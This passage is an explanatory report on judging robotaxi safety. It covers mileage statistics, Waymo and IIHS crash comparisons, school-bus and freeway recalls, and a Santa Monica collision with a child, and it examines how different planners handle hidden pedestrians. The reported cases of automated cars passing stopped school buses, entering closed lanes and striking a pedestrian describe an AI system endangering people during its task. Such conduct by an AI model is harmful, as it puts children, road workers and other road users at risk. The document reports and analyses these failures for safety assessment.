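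Reading the stated assumptions does not reveal every fault. In the Michigan test, Autoware.Universe sometimes got stuck after replanning its path around a vehicle that had edged into a small roundabout. This happened only when the two vehicles were in a particular relative position, and nothing in the stated assumptions indicated that it would. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it. Innes and Ramamoorthy also point out that the numerical solvers inside conventional controllers can return poor solutions without warning.

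A learned policy has no such list, so it can fail anywhere, including in easy situations. This weakens two shortcuts in the Michigan assessment. The competency test assumes that a car that passes one case will probably pass similar ones. That is reasonable for a braking formula, but a network might behave differently when only the colour of a van changes. The crash-rate test concentrates on manoeuvres that would be dangerous for a human driver. If a policy mishandles a merge that people find easy, that failure will occur in the test only about as often as in ordinary traffic, so a rare failure will almost never show up.

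Updates require more testing. If engineers change the braking limit in an explicit planner, they can work out which decisions the change affects and retest those. But retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation, including those the new data did not cover, so the tester has to estimate the crash rate again.

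## Reading the safety record on public roads

A crash rate measured in simulation is only as reliable as the simulation's model of how people behave. Driving on public roads avoids this problem because it involves real people, but serious crashes are so rare that a fleet has to drive a very long way before its record gives a reliable estimate of its serious-crash rate.

### How many miles are enough

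Suppose a car has a probability F of killing someone in any given mile. The chance that it drives n miles without a death is (1 − F)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−nF) when F is small. If that chance is 5%, a clean record over n miles would be surprising, so an assessor can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below F. Setting e^(−nF) = 0.05 gives nF = ln 20 ≈ 3. After n miles without an event, the 95% upper limit on the rate is therefore about

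3/n.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the research organisation RAND, applied this to the US death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles:

n ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet then had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million miles. Even 275 million miles is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far a fleet must drive to answer harder questions, and how much sooner it can answer them for injuries and for crashes of any kind:

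| What the record must show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No events, so a rate no higher than people's | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20% better than people's, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

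Once events have occurred, the assessor needs a Poisson interval, which gives the range of expected counts that fit the observed count x. The lower end of the 95% interval is the expected count at which x or more events would occur only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the expected count at which x or fewer would occur only 2.5% of the time. Dividing both ends by the miles driven gives the interval for the event rate per mile.

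| Events observed | 95% interval for the expected count |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 3.7 |
| 1 | 0.03 to 5.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 to 8.8 |
| 10 | 4.8 to 18.4 |
| 64 | 49 to 82 |
| 183 | 157 to 212 |

The interval in the first row ends at 3.7 instead of 3 because it allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, while the 3/n rule puts the whole 5% at the upper end.

Researchers can estimate the rate of minor crashes sooner than the rate of serious ones because minor crashes are more common, but it is a poor substitute. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reports, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. A low rate of such collisions is weak evidence about how often a car will hit someone who steps out from between stopped vehicles.

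### What Waymo's miles show

Waymo's (2026) results, released on September 24, cover 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta through June 2026. Waymo counts every crash of a given severity, whoever was at fault, and compares the total with what average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The human figures come from police crash records and mileage estimates for passenger vehicles in the same counties. These figures leave out freeways and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most.

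The counts below are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages. The last column comes from applying the Poisson interval to Waymo's count and treating the human figure as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
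| Pedestrian injured | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |

Chance cannot explain differences this large. Any serious doubt has to concern the human figures or the way Waymo selects its crashes.

Outside researchers have checked a smaller part of the record. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) examines the crash reports that companies filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) from 2021 to 2024. The researchers work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers. They removed duplicates and events that were not real crashes, then judged from each remaining crash's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met that standard, according to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).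 Waymo's driverless cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles.

Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers, according to Smart Cities Dive. The Poisson interval for Waymo's 64 crashes puts the reduction between 60% and 76%. The result depends on the researchers' judgement of each report, but the difference would disappear only if they had wrongly discarded more than two Waymo crashes for every one they kept.

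The two studies' results match much less closely for individual cities. The first three columns of figures show Waymo's results for injury crashes, and the last shows the IIHS result for all crashes serious enough to report to the police.

| City | Waymo, injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Reduction | IIHS result, all reportable crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% fewer |
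| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% fewer |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% fewer |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | 4% more |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | – |

San Francisco has Waymo's largest reduction in one study and one of the smallest in the other. Waymo's own injury rate varies little from city to city, while the human rate varies more than threefold, so the percentage reduction depends more on the human rate than on Waymo's. Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that the low IIHS figure for San Francisco may come from inconsistent reporting to the police. If police there record few crashes without injuries, a count of all crashes, unlike a count of injuries, will make human drivers look safer than they are. In Austin, Waymo had only begun limited operation in 2024, and the sample was small.

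### Objections to the human benchmark

**Unreported crashes.** Companies must report every injury, but human drivers often don't. Waymo therefore raises the human injury figure by assuming that 32% of injury crashes go unreported. Without that correction, the expected number of injury crashes falls from 1,024 to about 700, and Waymo's reduction falls from 82% to 74%. The figures for airbag deployments and serious injuries are not corrected this way, and they show reductions at least as large.

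Average drivers include those who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, and Streetsblog USA called the human standard "way too low" in a headline. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody records how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. According to Kalra and Paddock, alcohol is involved in 41% of fatal US crashes, distraction in 10% and fatigue in 2.5%. As a rough adjustment for these factors, removing half of the 58 expected serious crashes leaves 29, compared with Waymo's three. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared Waymo's cars with people driving cars from model years 2018 to 2021. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than those drivers.

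Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same places but not at the same times of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Human crash rates are higher late at night, so the comparison could be biased for or against Waymo, depending on when its cars are busiest. None of the five areas has much snow, so the results provide little evidence about winter driving.

A robotaxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to injure, so empty trips could lower the injury count even if the driving is no safer. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes.

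**Crashes without contact.** If a robotaxi stops abruptly and two other cars collide while avoiding it, the comparison leaves that crash out. Police records also omit vehicles that made no contact, so the rule treats robotaxis and human-driven cars alike. But a very cautious car might cause more such crashes than a person would. Teoh and colleagues found some evidence against this, as other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven ones.

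A common error is to compare a robotaxi fleet's crash rate with the national number of crashes per mile, which makes the fleet look worse than it is. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes over 3.2 trillion miles, or 1.9 crashes per million miles. Those crashes involved 10.5 million vehicles, or 3.3 vehicles per million miles. A fleet counts each of its own crashed vehicles, so the second rate is the correct comparison.

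### What is known about deaths

Waymo does not report deaths separately, because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Its most serious category contains three crashes, so at most three were fatal, unless there were others for which Waymo could not obtain a police report. If none was fatal, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.1 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, almost exactly the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used. If one was fatal, the Poisson interval runs from 0.01 to 2.1, and if all three were, from 0.2 to 3.2. In every case, Waymo's true rate could be far below the human rate or above it. The comparison is also loose, because the national figure includes freeways and counts deaths instead of fatal crashes.

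If Waymo's cars prevent deaths as effectively as they prevent injuries, we may soon know whether their death rate is lower than that of human drivers. If their true death rate were 80% below the human one, 580 million miles of driving would give an 87% chance of showing that it is lower. For a car only 20% safer than people, showing this would still take the 11 billion miles estimated by Kalra and Paddock.

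Waymo also cites a study in which it simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, with its software in place of one driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The 82% is more informative, because replacing a speeding or drunk driver with almost any law-abiding car would prevent many crashes. It still depends on how realistic the simulation was.

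### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a crash rate for the service that is comparable with Waymo's, because NHTSA requires companies to report crashes but not how far their cars drive or whether a person was supervising them. IIHS noted in July 2026 that Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage but other companies do not.

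Tesla's customers drive far more miles with its Full Self-Driving software, but they must watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Their crash rate measures the software and the driver together. It could make the software look too good, because drivers prevent some crashes, or too bad, because people who only supervise tend to stop paying attention.

If Tesla did publish its driverless mileage, readers could use the 3/n rule to judge whether it was enough for a comparison with human drivers. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes and 0.17 serious ones per million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its rates are no higher, Tesla would need at least 0.9 million miles without an injury crash and at least 18 million without a serious one.

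### One record, many versions

Waymo's 271.3 million miles combine every version of its software and hardware since driverless service began. Waymo says that splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyze, and that safety researchers commonly group versions of a technology, or even different manufacturers. Combining the miles is reasonable for estimating how many injuries Waymo's cars have prevented so far, but the combined record is much weaker evidence about the version on the road today.

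Suppose cars drive 20 million miles on one software release before the next replaces it. At Waymo's average rate, they would have about 13 injury crashes. A release that was 50% worse would lead to about 20, which chance alone could produce with an unchanged car. Even a release that doubled the rate of serious crashes would most likely have none before it was replaced. Crash counts therefore accumulate too slowly to catch most faults that an update introduces, and some faults may never cause a recorded crash.

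### Robotaxis and stopped school buses

US drivers must normally stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. On October 17, 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after media reports that a Waymo car had driven around a stopped school bus (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). By late November the Austin school district had documented 19 such cases. In one, according to the district's letter, quoted by The Robot Report, a car passed "while the student was still in the road." The district asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times, and Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so.

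Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed on December 10. Its software had long been designed to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a school bus was in the bus's way, and the car drove on. Engineers found the cause in October, and Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

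The old features had not caused this behaviour before, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average. The fault arose from combining them, so a test of the predictor alone could easily have missed it. Injury statistics would also have missed it, because nobody was hurt. The 19 passes without a collision do not show that the behaviour was safe, because by the 3/n rule they are compatible with a collision on about one pass in six.

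Crashes per mile will not reveal such faults, so an assessor needs a rate per encounter, such as the share of stopped school buses that the car passes illegally. Waymo's safety board compared its cars with human drivers on this behaviour before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give the rates.

### Whether the fix worked

The incidents continued after the update. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes one with a different cause. On January 12, 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a bus that was picking up children. It then prompted a remote assistant in Michigan to say whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles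 also passed the bus.

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 to find out whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* that this is nearly three quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, and that schools in Atlanta reported six incidents. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo completed the update (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

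That does not settle whether the fix failed. The faulty release was widely in use for only about two months, and the period after the fix was much longer, so even a lower rate could have produced more incidents. The total is concealed in NHTSA's public filing, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March. This is somewhat reassuring, but those months include the summer holidays, and a violation can lead to a citation only if someone records it. Both claims would be much easier to judge if we knew how many stopped buses Waymo's cars met before and after the update.

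### The recalls of November 2026

Later in November, Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles for two other faults. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that the cars had entered closed freeway lanes and had failed to stay stopped when police directed them by hand. Hale (2026), in *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet*, reports 11 entries into closed lanes. Waymo had no final fix for that fault and was keeping its cars off freeways in the meantime. An earlier recall in 2026, of 3,791 vehicles, also began with an interim change to operations (NHTSA, 2026).

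Waymo's published comparison excludes freeways, so a crash in a closed freeway lane would not have changed the 82% figure. Road workers and police officers on foot are also a tiny share of the people a car meets, so a planner could be dangerous to them and still have an excellent average safety record.

These recalls are compatible with the injury statistics, because a fleet can have far fewer injuries than human drivers while repeatedly making a mistake that few people would make. Someone deciding whether to allow robotaxis in a city needs the average injury rate, but to decide whether the cars may drive past a school at drop-off time, they need to know about the school bus incidents and NHTSA's separate investigation of a Waymo car that struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

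### What regulators accept as proof

Developers cannot use road miles to establish that a new release is safe before it carries passengers. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers would need other evidence, and that regulators should start with pilot projects and revise their rules as results came in. Most of this evidence now goes into a safety case, a structured argument, supported by test results, that a system is safe enough to use. Waymo says its own explains the system, the methods and measures used to test it, and the results. The aim is to show an "absence of unreasonable risk". Waymo checks every new software and hardware configuration against acceptance criteria before release, and uses crash statistics to check that process afterwards.

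The weakness of a safety case is that the company usually writes it, sets the criteria and runs the tests. Waymo says it evaluates every release this way, yet the August 2025 release went out with the school-bus fault. A reviewer should ask which situations the tests covered and how quickly the company would notice a fault they missed. In this case, about a month passed between the first known incident and the decision to release a fix.

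In the United States, no federal agency approves a car's driving software before release. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which mostly concern equipment and crash protection and include no driving test for software. NHTSA acts after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. Some states, including California, also require permits. Many other countries follow the UN approach, in which more of the checking happens before approval. The UN regulation on automated driving systems calls for a safety case, an audit of how the company manages safety, track and road tests, and monitoring once the cars are in use.

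The American system depends heavily on good data collected after release, and IIHS considers the current data inadequate for a large expansion. NHTSA amended its reporting order in 2025 to bring the damage threshold closer to the one for human drivers, but companies still do not have to report their mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to read each crash description to classify the crashes, and they call that method unsustainable as fleets grow.

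### Why the totals do not isolate the planner

Company totals compare a whole driving system with human drivers. Waymo's figures reflect its sensors, maps, perception, planner and safety checks, the remote assistants who respond to its cars' requests for help, and the company's decisions about where and when to drive. None of the results above shows how much the planner contributed, or whether a model-based planner would have done better or worse than a learned policy.

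Much of the improvement may come from things that any competent planner would do. Crashes between vehicles at intersections and single-vehicle crashes account for 459 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided. Obeying traffic lights and speed limits, and never being drunk or asleep, would prevent many of these. The fall in pedestrian injuries is more relevant to the worked example, but the published figures do not separate people who were in plain view from those who stepped out from between stopped vehicles.

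A company could compare two planners by assigning them at random to identical cars on the same streets. If one planner had Waymo's present injury-crash rate and the other had a rate 20% lower, each would have to drive about 415 million miles to show the difference by the standards of proof in the last row of Kalra and Paddock's table. That is more than Waymo's entire record. If the company counted only injured pedestrians, each planner would need about 11 billion miles.

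## Judging a collision with a hidden pedestrian

Company totals don't isolate the planner's performance, so an assessor also has to examine individual collisions. In one that closely resembles the worked example, a Waymo car with nobody inside struck a 9-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, at about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026. To judge the planner, an assessor has to consider separately whether the car was driving at the right speed before the girl became visible and how well it reacted once she was.

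### What happened

The most detailed public account is the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), released on March 3 and based partly on video from the school and the car. After dropping off a passenger in front of the school, the car turned left and drove north at 17 mph past five vehicles queuing at a stop sign in the oncoming lane. The girl got out of the fifth vehicle and crossed "at a rapid pace" between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The car braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, walked to the kerb and reported minor injuries.

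Early accounts differ. The notice that opened the federal investigation, NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), states that she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV, and outlets such as Insurance Journal repeated this. The difference matters because a planner that allows for hidden pedestrians only beside parked vehicles would not allow for one in a traffic queue.

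The collision happened in a 25 mph school zone, about 40 feet (12 m) past the end of a 15 mph one. The NTSB's facts do not justify the conclusion in Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* that the car had probably been speeding moments earlier. If the girl came into view when the car was about 5 m away, it was then 7 m past the boundary. It could have gone from 15 to 17 mph over that distance with a gentle acceleration of 0.9 m/s². The car's speed log would show whether it did. If so, the car obeyed the limit but was accelerating beside a queue of cars outside a school.

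The NTSB's account is preliminary and gives no probable cause. NHTSA's November 2026 query about school buses is a separate matter.

### How well the car reacted

Waymo says in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that its car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before contact. It adds that, according to its "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the initial speed and the braking but gives no impact speed.

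Waymo does not name the model. It is probably NIEON, which stands for a non-impaired driver with eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System*, describe how this reference driver works:

1. **Starting point.** The reference driver takes over the Waymo car's position and speed at the moment the conflict begins.
2. **Response time.** The clock starts when something surprising begins to happen. The response time is a fixed amount plus a multiple of how long the surprise takes to become clear.
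3. **Evasive action.** The driver's braking builds up by 30 m/s² per second, to a maximum of 8.3 m/s². The model also tries braking while swerving left and right.

In *Modeling Road User Response Timing in Naturalistic Traffic Conflicts*, Engström, Liu and colleagues (2022) fitted the response times to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes. Analysts follow written rules to mark by hand when each surprise begins and ends. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (Kusano, Beatty and colleagues, 2022), Waymo keeps the best outcome of the three evasive actions, although a real driver would have to choose one. Waymo also gives the reference driver faster responses to pedestrians and cyclists than to vehicles, but does not publish the values.

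The reference driver is a demanding standard for reactions because it is always attentive, and no real driver is. Scanlon and colleagues simulated 16 conflicts based on fatal crashes. Waymo's software prevented 12 of the collisions and the reference driver prevented 10.

### Checking the 14 mph figure

Outsiders can partly check Waymo's comparison. If Waymo's car and the reference driver both braked in a straight line, with the braking described above, slowing from 17 to 6 mph would take 4.1 m and slowing to 14 mph would take 2.1 m. A car at 17 mph covers the 2 m difference in about 0.25 s, so Waymo's figures imply that the reference driver would have started braking only about 0.25 s after Waymo's car did.

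If the car took 0.2 s to start braking, the reference driver took about 0.45 s. Engström and colleagues cite a traditional estimate of 1.5 s for reacting to a surprise intrusion, though they criticise using one figure for every situation. A driver who took 1.5 s would have hit the girl before braking. The comparison therefore does not seem unfair to human drivers, and the car's quick reaction probably made the impact less severe.

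The 14 mph figure is very sensitive to timing, however. If the reference driver had braked 0.1 s earlier, the impact speed would have been about 11.5 mph, and 0.1 s later it would have been about 15.8 mph. The result therefore depends on whether the response time is measured from when the girl's head appeared or from when she entered the car's lane. Waymo's post gives neither the starting moment nor the response time, so nobody outside the company can reproduce the figure.

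### Whether 17 mph was the right speed

NHTSA is asking whether the car "exercised appropriate caution", given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of children. Comparing the car with the reference driver cannot show whether it did, because the reference driver starts at the Waymo car's own speed. Scanlon and colleagues distinguish avoiding a conflict, for example by slowing down where something blocks the view, from avoiding a collision once the conflict has begun, and their model covers only collision avoidance.

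Assuming that a human driver would have started at the same speed can also make human drivers look better than they are, since many would have been driving faster than 17 mph. In KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, an academic named Riggs points out that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many drivers in school zones.

Waymo (2026) has since introduced the Reference Driver (ReD), a model that can also represent a driver who slows down before a conflict begins, which could help with NHTSA's question. But *Active inference as a model of collision avoidance behavior in human drivers* (Schumann, Engström and colleagues, 2025) tested it only on conflicts between vehicles: a car ahead braking, an oncoming car crossing into the lane, and a car failing to give way. The modelled driver also starts by assuming that others will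 follow the norms of the road, so it might not expect a child to run out of a queue. Waymo offers the research code under a non-commercial licence, so researchers can test this themselves.

The car's speed before the girl appeared matters because so little time was left afterwards. *I Know You Can't See Me* also found short times in 80 simulated crashes between vehicles that had been hidden from each other, with an average of 1.65 s between first sight and impact. Drivers take an average of 1.3 to 1.5 s to respond, which leaves at most 0.35 s for braking or swerving.

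The effect of a different speed in Santa Monica can be estimated with the reaction time and braking from the worked example, 0.2 s and 7 m/s². If the car hit the girl at exactly 6 mph (2.7 m/s), its distance from her at first sight was

7.6 × 0.2 + (7.6² − 2.7²)/(2 × 7) ≈ 5.1 m.

The table keeps that distance and braking the same and changes only the starting speed:

| Speed when the girl appears | Result |
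|---|---|
| 25 mph, the posted limit | Impact at about 21 mph |
| 20 mph | Impact at about 13 mph |
| 17 mph | Impact at 6 mph |
| 16 mph | The car just stops in time |
| 15 mph | The car stops 0.6 m short |

By this estimate, the car would have avoided her if the 15 mph zone had extended another 40 feet and the car had kept to that limit.

This calculation is only illustrative because the real distance and braking are not public. The assumed reaction time makes little difference, since leaving it out gives a threshold of √(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph. The impact speed matters more. Waymo says only that it was under 6 mph, and if it was 3 mph, the threshold would be nearly 17 mph. The girl had also crossed most of the car's width when it hit her, so a car arriving slightly later might have missed her even without stopping.

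Even so, 16 mph may still have been too fast. If the girl had appeared 3 m ahead, a car doing 15 mph would have hit her at about 10 mph, and only a car doing less than about 12 mph could have stopped. An assessor has to judge the speed by the information available to the car before she appeared. It was drop-off time, children and a crossing guard were nearby, and cars were queuing outside the school. Police said the girl crossed away from the crosswalk and the crossing guard, according to Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo-student collision near elementary school*. That may affect who was at fault, but a car near a school should allow for some children doing this.

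If the queue was 35 m long, passing it at 15 mph instead of 17 would have taken only 0.6 s longer. Suppose hitting a child at 6 mph counts as 3,000 s of delay, far less than the 100,000 s assumed earlier for an impact at 19 mph. Slowing down is then worthwhile if the chance of such a collision exceeds 2 in 10,000. In the worked example, the chance of someone stepping out at drop-off time is 1 in 1,000 for each gap. These figures favour a lower speed, but nobody has published the real chance for a street like this one.

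### What to ask about each kind of planner

With a POMDP planner, an investigator could ask for the probability it gave to a person in the gap behind the Suburban. There are three main possibilities, and each points to a different repair:

- The planner had no variable for undetected people. Its model needs one.
- It had one, but put the chance at 1 in 100,000 despite the children nearby. The way it updates its belief needs correcting.
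- It put the chance at 1 in 1,000 and still held 17 mph. The problem is then the weight it gives to a collision, or a search that missed the danger.

With a worst-case bound, the investigator would ask how fast the planner assumed a hidden person could move. Suppose the edge of the hidden area was y metres to the side of the car's path. A person moving at speed w takes y/w seconds to cover that distance, so a car travelling at speed v first sees them from at least vy/w metres away. With the braking used above, it can stop in time if

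v ≤ 14(y/w − 0.2).

If y is 1 m and the person walks at 1.25 m/s, the limit is about 19 mph, so the planner would allow 17 mph. If the person runs at 3 m/s, the limit falls to about 4 mph, but moving the car another metre to the side raises the limit to nearly 15 mph. The investigator should therefore ask about the car's position in its lane as well as its speed.

A learned policy may contain no number for the chance of a hidden child. An investigator could ask how many of its training examples showed children getting out of queuing cars, and how fast the recorded drivers passed them. The investigator could also replay the approach in simulation, using the same software release, and change one thing at a time:

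1. Remove the other children and the crossing guard.
2. Move the end of the 15 mph zone 40 feet further north.
3. Replace the queue with an empty lane.

If only the second change affected the speed before the girl appeared, the policy was probably following the speed limit rather than responding to the danger. Each replay has to be closed-loop and start well before she appears. The investigator should also replay the unedited scene in the simulator, because a network may react to flaws in the simulated images.

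A hybrid planner requires all these questions, and one more about whether the network, the rules or the safety layer set the speed.

### What is not public about Waymo's planner

Waymo has not disclosed whether its trajectory generator or its separate checking layer allows for people the sensors have not detected, or whether the car drives below the posted limit near schools at drop-off time. The NTSB identifies the car's system only as Waymo's fifth generation and does not give the software release. Its account also omits the distance at which the girl became visible, the moment the brakes came on and the car's distance from the queue.

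NHTSA has asked for much of this. It asked Waymo how it determines the speed limit in school zones and how its cars detect children, including groups of them. It also requested video of the collision alongside the car's planned paths and its predictions for other road users, with an explanation of the car's decisions. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes these questions but not the answers. If the car's planner does not represent people it has not yet detected, the requested predictions would not show how it treated the girl while she was hidden.
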